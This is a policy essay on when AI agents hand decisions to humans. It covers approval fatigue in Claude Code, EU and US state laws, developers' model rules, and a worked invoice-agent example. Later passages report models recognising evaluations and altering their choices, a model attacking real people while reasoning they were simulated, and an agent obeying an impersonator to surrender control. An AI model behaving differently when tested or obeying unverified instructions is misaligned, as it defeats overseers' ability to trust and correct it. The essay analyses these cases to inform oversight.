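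As users gained experience, they moved from approving each step towards stepping in when something looked wrong. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among new users to about 9% among experienced ones.

Anthropic interprets the extra interruptions as a sign of active monitoring. That is plausible, but users who approve every step have less need to interrupt, so some increase would follow just from no longer approving each step. The figures don't show what share of the agent's mistakes either group caught. The longest turns are also getting harder to monitor. Most turns last under a minute, but the longest 0.1% nearly doubled in length between October 2025 and January 2026, to more than 45 minutes.

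Anthropic examined almost a million individual actions by its customers' agents outside Claude Code. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. Claude assigned these labels, and Anthropic often couldn't see what happened before or after an action.

### Approval by habit

Claude Code originally asked for permission before it ran a command or changed a file, unless the user chose otherwise. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate alone doesn't show that people had stopped paying attention. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval,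 which come up less often and are easier to compare with what the user wanted.

In an experiment on how often people miss dangerous requests, Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replace one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers had less to lose than real users because they weren't working on their own projects, but that doesn't easily explain why the rate fell within a session.

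An automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. People caught only six of the 116 it let through, so using both would have stopped 943. The announcement doesn't report how often the check blocked harmless commands in this experiment.

Since August, this check has been the default for new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans. When it blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user to approve each action. These numerical triggers for hand-off resemble those in vehicle rules, but the company chose the numbers itself.

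Cursor, which makes a competing coding tool, has a similar check that blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews. The tool interrupts the user at least once in about 7% of chats in that mode. Fewer requests should leave people with more attention for each one, and the decline in Anthropic's experiment supports that. Neither company's figures show whether users make better decisions about the remaining requests.

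## What laws and developers' rules require of general-purpose models

Laws on general-purpose models mostly regulate the developer, which must assess risks, publish documents and report incidents. They rarely cover what a model must do when it reaches its limits. For example, Claude Code asks for approval again after three blocked actions in a row, but no law required Anthropic to program it that way. The main exceptions are state laws on what chatbots must do when users may be at risk of suicide.

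*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveys forty laws, standards and company frameworks on AI. Only seven contain a binding requirement to stop a system or service, or to make stopping possible. Even these rely on a person, company or authority to decide that something has gone wrong, so they concern override more than hand-off.

The table compares six instruments that cover general-purpose models or the agents built on them. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) contains the text of California's law, and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) contains the text of New York's.

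| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | Nearest clause to a hand-off |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | In force; the Commission can enforce them since August 2026 | The Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | If the risks aren't acceptable, the developer will "not make the model available on the market", or will restrict, withdraw or recall it |
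| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Large developers must describe how they manage the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms" |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Nearly the same as California's |
| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | Voluntary | Recommends human approval at important points, such as before an irreversible action |
| AI Risk Management Framework of NIST, the US standards institute | Voluntary | Mechanisms to disengage or deactivate a system are "in place and applied" |

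Only Singapore's framework describes a hand-off, and no company has to follow it.

### The EU's rules for models

Under the AI Act, every developer of a general-purpose model must document it and inform the companies that build on it. Developers of the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk", must also evaluate them, reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. None of these duties specifies when a model must withhold an answer or ask a person.

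The Code of Practice gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. It includes a commitment not to release a model with unacceptable risks, but each developer decides what is acceptable, and the commitment applies to the whole product, not to a single doubtful case. The Code also lists loss of control among the risks that developers must consider, meaning "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". But it doesn't discuss particular remedies such as emergency stops or oversight protocols for agents, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026). A developer could reduce the risk with an approval step or in some other way.

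It is also unclear how far the Act covers models that a company is still testing. Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026, as summarised by Reuters, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers the companies' internal tests. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except testing in real-world conditions. But Article 55 requires developers to address systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. If the exemption takes precedence over Article 55, the Act will hardly apply to an agent that works only inside the company that made it.

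### Does Article 14 fit agents?

An agent that a company uses to sort job applications will also have to meet Article 14, on human oversight, once the duties for high-risk systems apply. Many other agents won't have to, because their uses aren't on the high-risk list.

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the article suits agents poorly even where it applies, because it assumes that overseers can follow the system's behaviour in real time and halt or reverse it. An agent may act faster than anyone can read, and may pass parts of the job to other agents. An automatic emergency stop works only if its designers foresaw the events that should trigger it. Reversing an agent's actions requires a safe earlier state to return to, and there may be none once the agent has sent a confidential file to the wrong person.

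Perez adds that an agent has no single off switch. He identifies at least six places where someone could halt an agent, from the model itself to the power supply, and different companies often control them. If the developer cuts off the model, instructions that the agent has already issued may still go through. For example, if an overseer stops an agent after it has placed 20 of 50 orders, the stop prevents at most the remaining 30 and doesn't cancel the first 20.

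Gardhouse and colleagues also doubt that the Act obliges an organisation using an agent to carry out elaborate oversight measures specified by the provider. That reading is open to challenge, since Article 26 requires such organisations, which the Act calls deployers, to follow the instructions for use. Gardhouse and colleagues make a stronger case that the Act doesn't require model developers to give companies building agents on their models the detail they need to know when those models are likely to fail.

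Perez used two language models to classify 1,213 reported incidents of AI harm, and the models classified none as unstoppable in principle. In 632 of the incidents, nobody stopped the system because either legal authority (506 cases) or the necessary technology (126 cases) was missing. This suggests that better law would often help.

The same data give the reply much weaker support for agents. Of the 632 cases, 35 involved highly autonomous systems, and 30 of those lacked the technology. Most of the 30 were vehicles and robots, and only six were software agents, too few for a firm conclusion about tools like Claude Code. Perez also warns that the classification by autonomy was among the least reliable.

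Article 14 also allows a more promising approach that doesn't depend on someone watching the agent. A provider can make the agent pause and defer to the overseer before any payment or deletion, so that the overseer judges the action before it happens and doesn't have to override or reverse it. The article doesn't require such a pause, however, and the pause is of little use if people approve by habit, as many of Anthropic's paid testers seem to have done.

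### California and New York: reports after the event

SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework" for managing catastrophic risk. The law counts a single incident as a catastrophe if it causes death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. If an agent deleted a company's records when it should have asked first, and this caused $20 million in losses, the incident would be far below that threshold.

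Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state. Two of the four kinds could include a missed hand-off without a catastrophe:

- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

The law doesn't define loss of control, so it's unclear whether an agent that merely failed to ask for help would count. The second kind requires deception of the developer, so deceiving a customer isn't enough.

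New York's RAISE Act uses almost the same definitions as California's law. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, according to the text from the New York State Senate, compared with 15 days in California. Both states require developers to tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. As Perez notes, neither law gives anyone the power to interrupt the model.

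The two laws could still make a hand-off rule binding indirectly, because a large developer has to comply with its own framework. Suppose the framework requires agents to get a person's approval before changing the company's security systems. If the developer lets them skip that step, it breaks the law, and in New York it could face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. But the developer decides whether to include such a rule, and it can remove the rule later if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

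Congress may still override both laws. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports on a draft that would also override state AI laws.

### Official guidance on agents

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. The framework advises companies to limit what an agent can do and to decide in advance where a person must approve its next step, especially before high-stakes or irreversible actions. It also warns that reviewers may come to trust the agent too much. It covers what triggers a hand-off and who receives it more directly than Article 14 of the EU AI Act does, though companies choose their own checkpoints.

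NIST's framework dates from 2023, before agents were widely used. The clause in the table covers people's ability to switch a system off, but doesn't address whether the system can detect when it needs human help. In February 2026 NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation announced an initiative on standards for agents. Its early work concerned security and identity, such as how a website can identify the person an agent is acting for. This matters for hand-off because an agent has to identify whose approval counts, but it doesn't determine when the agent should request that approval.

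### Referring users at risk of suicide

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in effect since January 2026, comes closest to imposing a legal duty to defer. It covers "companion chatbots", which give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. A chatbot may qualify even if it wasn't designed for companionship, so Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, expect the definition to include some general-purpose chatbots. The definition excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service.

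An operator may not let its chatbot talk to users unless the operator has a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. If a user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm, the operator must show a notification that refers the user to a crisis service, such as a hotline or text line.

This is weaker than a full hand-off because the crisis service knows nothing about the user unless the user makes contact. The statute also doesn't specify what should happen if the user ignores the notification and keeps typing. Perez counted thirteen such laws in twelve states, and none requires the operator to end the conversation. Georgia, Connecticut and Washington go a little further and forbid statements designed to discourage the user from taking a break.

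The evidence requirements are weaker still. Operators must publish details of the protocol and use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", a phrase that the law doesn't define. From July 2027 they must also report each year how many referrals they issued, but that figure can't show whether the referrals went to the right people. Suppose two chatbots each have 10,000 conversations in which a user expresses suicidal thoughts. The first issues referrals in 9,000 of them and the second in 5,000, and each also issues enough needless referrals to bring its total to 40,000. Both would report the same number, even though the first missed 10% of the cases and the second missed half.

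People injured because an operator broke the law can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. A lawsuit might reveal the missing figures, but only after someone has been harmed.

### Adam's Law and the pause that failed

California went further for children in September 2026 with SB 1119, known as Adam's Law. Most of its duties start in July 2027. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) requires the operator to always provide a clear referral to a crisis service. If the operator determines that there is a "credible and imminent threat" of suicide or self-harm, it must also connect the child directly to the 988 crisis line or an equivalent, notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's (unless that could put the child in serious danger), or do both.

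Notifying a parent hands the matter to another person, because the parent learns of the danger even if the child does nothing. If an operator offers only the direct connection, the child still has to take the next step.

The law also requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop a companion chatbot from attempting to diagnose or treat a child's physical or mental health, unless the product was designed for that purpose and the FDA regulates it as a medical device. This duty to abstain applies however confident the model is, and even if its diagnosis would be correct. A child's session must also end after an hour by default, whether or not the child is in distress, and only a parent can change that default.

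Adam's Law requires better evidence than SB 243 does. By January 2028, operators must test whether representative samples of children and parents can find and use the safety features. UN Regulation No. 157 doesn't require carmakers to test hand-offs on ordinary drivers in this way. Independent auditors must also document tests of whether the operator's safeguards work, and the first audits of existing products are due by 2029. However, the law sets no maximum rate of missed referrals. The full audit reports are not public, and operators with revenue below $500 million are exempt from audits until 2032.

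A stricter California bill, the PAUSE Act, did not become law. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the bill would have required a chatbot to show a warning and a referral after a user's first credible statement of intent to harm themselves or somebody else. After a second such statement within 72 hours, the chatbot would have had to stop conversing until a human moderator had reviewed the statement. Unlike any of the enacted chatbot laws, the bill specified a trigger, a signal, a receiver and a fallback.

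CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, opposed the bill unless legislators amended it. It argued that such prescriptive rules raised privacy concerns and could stop companies from adapting as clinical guidance changed. The pause could also leave people waiting. A service with 1,000 pauses a night and ten-minute reviews would need about 21 moderators on eight-hour shifts, and more at peak times. Until a moderator was free, a person who had twice talked about suicide would get no reply from the chatbot. That could be safer than a harmful conversation but worse than a supportive one, and counting referrals doesn't show which kind of conversation is more common.

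### The FDA and therapy chatbots

The FDA's authority depends largely on what a maker intends its product to do. A chatbot sold to treat depression would normally be a medical device, whereas a general-purpose chatbot that people confide in usually isn't. In January 2026 the agency revised its guidance on low-risk "general wellness" products, which it mostly leaves alone. These may claim to help people relax or manage stress, but not to treat a mental illness. A developer can therefore stay outside device review by making modest claims, even if some of its users are seriously ill.

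In November 2025 the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee discussed mental health devices that use generative AI, none of which the agency had yet authorised. The FDA asked the committee to consider a hypothetical therapy chatbot for adults with depression, first as a prescription product and then as one available without a prescription. The second version is harder to make safe because no clinician already knows the patient and can take over in a crisis. The committee only advises the agency, so its discussion did not require chatbots to hand patients over to a person.

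The strictest health rules therefore apply to the products that make the biggest claims. Under Adam's Law, a general-purpose chatbot that counts as a companion will have to avoid diagnosing minors, but this rule doesn't apply to users aged 18 or older.

### What developers tell their models to do

Large developers write two kinds of rules for themselves. Their safety frameworks govern whether the company should develop or release a model. According to Perez, the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI provide for delaying or halting development, or withholding release, but none commits the company to making a running model easy to interrupt. Rules on hand-off appear in the second kind of document, which describes how the model itself should behave.

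Anthropic's constitution, from January 2026, mostly explains the reasons for the behaviour Anthropic wants from Claude and sets few firm rules. On override, it asks Claude to give priority to not undermining appropriate human oversight. On hand-off, it says Claude should consider pausing for confirmation just before a destructive action. Claude may also report that it can't find a way to do a task as specified, which Anthropic prefers to evading a safeguard. When someone's life is at risk, Claude should refer the user to emergency services or give basic safety information, even if the company that deployed it has restricted it to another subject. This trigger is wider than SB 243's because it includes a heart attack as well as suicidal thoughts.

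The late-2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec rank giving no answer above giving a wrong one, the reverse of what most benchmarks reward. Under the Spec, an agent should work within a scope agreed with the user, including which side effects are acceptable and when the agent must pause for clarification or approval. When the agent pauses therefore depends largely on the user, who may not know where it is likely to go wrong.

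Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, from September 2026, is the most categorical. It places human control above completing the task, and a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Suppose an agent updating a customer database finds that its account lacks permission, then discovers an administrator's password in an old file. It must not use the password and must report that the update failed. The rule is clear when a restriction is explicit. It is less helpful when the agent has permission for an action that its user would have wanted to discuss first.

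Anthropic and OpenAI use their documents in training. Microsoft had not yet trained models on its document when it published the draft, but it plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027. Training a model on a rule doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it, so testing matters as much for these models as it does for cars.

Public testing is incomplete. In February 2025, OpenAI said it had begun testing its models with difficult prompts written for the principles in the Model Spec, and it published early results. Anthropic reports some tests of behaviour when it releases a model. But neither company's document sets a maximum rate of missed or needless hand-offs, so there is no pass mark for judging the results. Outside researchers wrote benchmarks such as AbstentionBench, but not to check any company's rules.

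The companies can also revise these documents without a regulator's approval. SB 53 prohibits large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they comply with their published frameworks for catastrophic risk. This rule does not cover a promise that a model will ask before it deletes a customer's files, unless the developer has chosen to include that promise in its framework.

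## Which sector rules could carry over to general-purpose models

No regulator sets a minimum standard for how well a general-purpose model hands over to a person, so some researchers have looked for lessons in sectors where regulators already approve dangerous products. *Safe before sale* (2023), from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, draws on interviews with 20 experts to examine the FDA's approach. It concludes that the risks of general-purpose models may equal or exceed those of the highest-risk medical devices. It also concedes that the FDA mostly judges devices in narrow contexts, because they are not general-purpose. Sector rules should therefore transfer best to products that use a general-purpose model for one job.

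Suppose an AI agent is allowed to pay a company's invoices, about 2,000 of which arrive by email each month. The agent reads each invoice, compares it with the company's order and pays it through the company's bank. The figures for this agent are invented.

### A declared domain

Without stated limits, it is hard to tell a missed hand-off from an ordinary mistake. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run an office vending machine. Claude sold metal cubes below cost and offered to deliver products in person. A declared operational design domain could have excluded both, and either would then have counted as a breach.

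A car's domain consists largely of conditions that engineers can measure, such as speed and rain. Nobody could write a similar list for everything people ask of a language model. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the EU AI Act assumes systems have clear boundaries and fairly stable risks when they go into use, and that agents fit neither assumption well. In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, a paper on AI in power grids and other infrastructure, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) add that some crises are impossible to model in advance. A declared domain would leave out these crises too.

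These objections are much weaker if the declaration covers a product instead of the model. The Ada Lovelace Institute recommends a similar division, with one approval gate for the model and another for high-risk applications, where existing sector agencies would review particular uses. The company can also enforce much of an agent's domain without relying on the model. Perez explains that a model only produces a request, which a conventional program with access to the account carries out. A bank, for example, can refuse payments to any account that isn't on a list, while a carmaker has no such control over fog on a motorway.

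The invoice agent may pay on its own only when the supplier is on the company's list, the amount is €5,000 or less and the invoice matches an order. The bank enforces the first two conditions by requiring an employee's signature for any payment that fails either one.

The declaration should also state how much the agent may do without human involvement. Perez cites a scale of agent autonomy from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (full), but a single level would describe the invoice agent poorly. Sharma and Pursiainen instead distinguish four modes of oversight: full automation, supervision with a power to override, mandatory approval, and human-set goals and limits. They recommend choosing the mode by task and risk, and accept that one system may need several. For example, the invoice agent pays routine bills automatically and waits for approval of doubtful ones, within limits set by the finance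 director.

### Triggers that a program can check

UN Regulation No. 157 requires carmakers to declare the types of situation that lead to a transition demand, which is a request for the driver to take over. A company can likewise declare the types of situation in which an invoice agent will hand off to a person.

| Trigger | What detects it |
|---|---|
| The supplier is new, or its bank details have changed | Payment program |
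| The invoice exceeds €5,000, or payments to one supplier exceed €10,000 in a week | Payment program |
| There is no matching order, or the price is more than 2% above it | Payment program |
| The invoice may duplicate an earlier one | Payment program |
| The agent can't reconcile the invoice with the order, for example after a partial delivery | The model |

The first four triggers don't depend on the model's confidence. This is an advantage because some models barely respond to a stated confidence threshold, as Moon found.

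Harm can build up through steps that each look harmless. Perez describes such drift as the common failure in realistic settings. A dishonest supplier could split a false bill for €12,000 into three invoices of €4,000. The weekly limit would stop the third if they arrived in the same week, but not if they arrived a month apart.

A longer record would help. Perez cites a study in which a simple monitor detected about 95% of an agent's violations, on average almost four steps in advance. Each month, the company could also have an employee check 20 randomly chosen payments that the agent made alone. This would show roughly how many hand-offs were missed, including those that no listed trigger covers. The fixed triggers are still worth having because a tester can check whether each one works.

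### A receiver who is ready

A Level 3 car monitors whether its driver is available to take over. An AI agent's request for approval may reach an employee who is on holiday, or one who clicks "approve" without reading it. Software can't easily tell whether an office worker is paying attention, and tracking the worker's eyes with a camera would be too intrusive for a task like processing invoices.

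But an invoice can wait, so the agent needs much less readiness from the approver. It can check the staff calendar and send the request to someone who is at work and has authority to approve the payment. It might write that it has held €4,200 because the supplier's bank details changed on Monday, and that payment is due on the 14th. It should tell the approver to phone the supplier on the number in the company's records, not the one on the invoice. To approve the payment, the approver has to enter the last four digits of the account number that the supplier confirms. This makes approval by habit much harder, though it doesn't prove that the approver is attentive.

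The agent also needs a way to verify who is answering, which is rarely a problem when the human is a driver already in the seat. In one case that Perez describes, a stranger simply copied the owner's display name, and the agent obeyed his orders to give up administrative control, erase its files and shut down. The payment program should therefore verify approvals through the company's login system rather than rely on the model to judge whether a message sounds like the finance director.

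### How many requests can one person answer?

Sharma and Pursiainen warn that constant alerts can overload operators, causing delays and misinterpretation. In Anthropic's experiment, paid testers also caught fewer dangerous commands as a session went on. Every new trigger may therefore make people worse at answering the requests they already get.

Suppose 10 of the 2,000 invoices each month are fraudulent or wrong, and one employee answers all the agent's requests over 20 working days.

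| Policy | Requests a day | Bad invoices sent to the employee | Share the employee catches | Caught per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about every invoice | 100 | 10 | 10% | 1.0 |
| Broad triggers | 18 | 9 | 45% | 4.1 |
| Narrow triggers | 6 | 8 | 60% | 4.8 |

The broad triggers select one more bad invoice than the narrow ones, but the employee catches fewer overall. A careful employee might do as well with 18 requests as with six, so the company should measure its own catch rates by planting false invoices among the real requests. It should also set a daily limit for each approver and declare that limit as part of the design. Requests above the limit would have to wait or go to someone else. If the program approved them automatically, a fraudster could get a false invoice paid by flooding the queue.

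Even the best policy in the table lets through more than half of the bad invoices. Approval cannot replace the bank's list of accounts, which works equally well however many payments are made in a day.

### Holding the payment

The fallback seems much easier for an invoice than for a car, which needs working brakes and somewhere to stop. If the first approver doesn't answer within four working hours, the request goes to a deputy, who has until the end of the next working day. If neither responds, the agent leaves the payment on hold and records the checks it has completed, what it found and what remains to be done.

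Regulation No. 157's rule that requests for planned events must leave enough time to stop safely also carries over. If the two approvers may take up to two working days and the bank needs one more, the agent should ask at least three working days before the invoice is due. Holding a €4,000 payment for an extra week at 8% annual interest costs about €6, so a short delay is usually far cheaper than paying a fraudster.

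But some stops do serious harm. Perez compares AI systems with chemical plants, where an abrupt shutdown can cause the release it was meant to prevent, so trained operators have to shut the plant down in the right sequence. Driverless cars have done harm by moving, as in the Cruise crash, and by waiting, as in the San Francisco power cut. An invoice agent might stop after the bank has sent a payment but before the agent has recorded it, and could then pay the same bill again when it restarts. Holding a payment can also do harm if the supplier responds by cutting off a clinic's electricity or medicines.

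Engineers can prevent the double payment by giving each invoice a unique number and having the bank reject a second payment with the same number. The agent can finish or cancel the payment in progress before it stops. For essential suppliers, the company can set shorter deadlines and have the system phone a manager when nobody answers.

This works because payments are separate and the agent can stop between them. An agent moving a live database may have no safe stopping point until it finishes, and one that has emailed a confidential file can't take it back. In such cases the agent needs approval before it starts, and it should state in its request how far it can go before stopping becomes dangerous.

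The company also needs a fallback in case it loses the model altogether. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Perez reports that Anthropic couldn't separate users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and one of them, Claude Fable 5, did not return worldwide until 1 July. A company that used Fable 5 to pay its bills would have needed another model or employees who still knew how to do the job.

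### Evidence before release

The Ada Lovelace Institute wants developers to prove that their models are safe before release, with independent audits as part of the approval process. But a review cited by Perez found that 25 of 30 AI agents had no published results from internal safety tests.

For the invoice agent, testers could run 600 test invoices through a copy of the payment system. Half would be ordinary, and the other half would contain 60 for each of the five triggers. To pass, the agent would have to miss none of the 300 hand-offs and make no more than 15 needless ones. If it missed none, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate would be about 1% for that mix of cases, but about 5% for each trigger separately. Testers would also leave 50 requests unanswered to check that every payment stayed on hold, and cut the connection at each stage to check for double payments.

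The institute acknowledges several problems with FDA-style approval. High compliance costs could favour large companies, regulators may depend on the industry for expertise, and a test of narrow uses could miss unexpected capabilities. Model updates are another problem, because an agent that passed in March may run on a different model in April.

Costs and updates are smaller problems for this agent. Retinal screening needed a clinical trial, while a computer can rerun the 600-invoice test overnight. The developer could commit to repeating the test before each update, much as a device maker uses a predetermined change control plan. The developer would need fresh invoices each time, or it might tune the agent to the old ones.

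No government is likely to review every invoice agent, so many developers would probably run the test themselves. The Ada Lovelace Institute argues that regulators and independent bodies should lead in developing metrics, to avoid conflicts of interest and gaming. Developers would then at least not choose their own pass marks. *FDA for AI* (2024), an expert memo from the AI Now Institute, adds that record-keeping inside companies gives authorities legal grounds for enforcement later. The invoice developer should therefore keep its failed runs as well as the one that passed.

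Another Ada Lovelace study, covered in ITPro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute*, found that evaluations alone can't establish whether a product built on a general-purpose model is safe. *Safe before sale* also recommends reporting incidents after release, including near misses. For the invoice agent, a near miss might be a false bill that an employee noticed only because the supplier's name looked odd.

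### Models that recognise a test

The planted invoices are good evidence only if the agent treats them as it would treat real ones. In 96% of runs in a pre-release test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns more generally that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

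A model may consider that possibility and still behave the same way. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses more worrying figures from Anthropic. The company examined Mythos 5.2's internal workings during automated audits and linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% for the earlier Opus 5. According to cheema, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour, so readers can't correct the safety results for it. The rate for planted invoices might be much lower, since a routine bill looks less like a test than many audit scenarios.

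A model can also mistake a real situation for a test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied an incident in which Mythos 5 tried to attack real, uninvolved people during a UK AISI security evaluation. When they recreated the situation, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. An invoice agent that made the same mistake might send real money carelessly. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour in tests as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A developer therefore shouldn't dismiss a failed test just because the agent reasoned that the invoices were fake.

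Car regulators have faced a similar problem. Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, which barely moves when a car is tested on rollers in a laboratory. The emissions controls worked fully during a test, but on the road the cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides than the law allowed. Researchers at West Virginia University helped expose the difference by measuring emissions on the road with portable equipment.

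The authorities responded with punishment and new tests. Perez lists a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion, prison sentences of 40 and 84 months for two people, and a consumer settlement of about $10 billion. In 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency told carmakers that it would also test cars under other conditions the cars might meet in normal use. From September 2017, the EU required new types of car to pass an on-road emissions test, which it had begun developing before the scandal.

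Punishment suits Volkswagen's case better than a language model's, because people at Volkswagen designed the software to cheat, whereas a model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. The road test is the more useful precedent because it can reveal a difference in behaviour whatever the cause.

The equivalent for the invoice agent is to plant false bills in the live queue, with payments going to accounts that the testers control. Suppose the agent misses 3 of 300 hand-offs (1%) in the copied system and 15 of 300 (5%) in the live one. That difference is too large to put down to chance, so the company should rely on the live figure and find out what differs between the two settings. Employees should know that such tests take place, but not when.

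Live testing has limits, because a sufficiently capable model might recognise the planted bills too. It would also be irresponsible to give an agent a real chance to wipe a hospital's records to see whether it asks first. Evidence about the most dangerous actions will have to come from simulations that the model may recognise, and this is a good reason to block those actions through permissions.

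### Who takes the blame?

A developer can also use hand-offs to protect itself. Perez uses the term "liability sponge", coined by the researchers Madeleine Clare Elish and Tim Hwang, for a person who absorbs the blame for a system without really controlling it. An employee who approves 100 invoices a day is in that position. If a payment turns out to be false, the developer can point to the employee's name beside it in the log.

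Suppose a false invoice costs the company €4,000, an employee catches 60% of those the agent refers, and each check takes €24 of staff time, including a phone call. Referring an invoice saves money on average if the chance that it is false is above

24 ÷ (4,000 × 0.6) = 1%

A developer that must compensate customers only for payments the agent makes alone has a reason to refer invoices well below 1%, because the customer pays for the checks. A developer that owes no compensation, and whose customers complain about interruptions, has a reason to refer almost nothing. Both could honestly describe their choice as good design, the first as "keeping people in control" and the second as "saving time".

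Making developers liable whenever their agents act alone would discourage them from referring too few decisions to humans, but it could push them to refer every decision. Carmakers have faced a similar choice, since they accept liability at Level 3 but not at Level 2. They have retreated from Level 3, though cost and weak demand also help explain why. An agent developer could shift liability more easily than a carmaker, by adding an "approve" button to every action.

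A better contract would make the customer responsible for an approved payment only if the hand-off met three conditions: the message gave the real reason for the request, the approver had the agreed time to respond, and the number of requests that day was below the declared limit. The developer would also report missed and needless hand-offs. Large customers could negotiate such terms now, but small ones would probably need a law or a standard contract.

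### Why the scheme fails for a chat assistant

An open-ended chat assistant has none of the features that make the invoice agent manageable.

| | Invoice agent | Chat assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | Listed suppliers, amounts and orders | Almost anything a user may ask |
| Trigger | Mostly checks by a conventional program | Mostly the model's reading of the conversation |
| Receiver | A named employee and a deputy | Usually the user, who may be a child or unwell |
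| Fallback | Hold the payment | No answer, which may be harmful |
| Evidence | Planted cases of five known kinds | A sample of conversations that can't cover every kind |

The hardest problem to fix is finding someone to take over. The invoice agent passes a doubtful case to someone who can find out more. When a chat assistant can't tell whether a mole is cancerous, it passes the question back to the user, who doesn't know either. It can recommend a doctor, but it can't check whether one is available. A developer could employ people to take over, but few developers could staff a service for every subject in every language.

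Declining to answer isn't always safe either. If a parent asks how much medicine is dangerous for a toddler who has just swallowed some, the assistant should direct the parent to emergency help at once. But a user writing a crime novel might ask almost the same question and need no referral.

Developers can still apply the scheme to narrow parts of a chat assistant's work. California's rules on suicidal users partly do this, since a specific type of conversation triggers a referral to a crisis service. A developer could add questions about medicine doses or chest pain, each with its own planted test cases and a limit on missed referrals.

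But the model first has to recognise that a conversation belongs to one of these groups. A user may say the tablets belong to a friend, or mention chest pain halfway through a question about a gym routine. If the model recognises 90% of urgent medical conversations and responds properly to 99% of those, it responds properly to only about 89% of all urgent medical conversations. A test that uses questions already labelled as medical emergencies could give a score of 99% and miss most of the failures.
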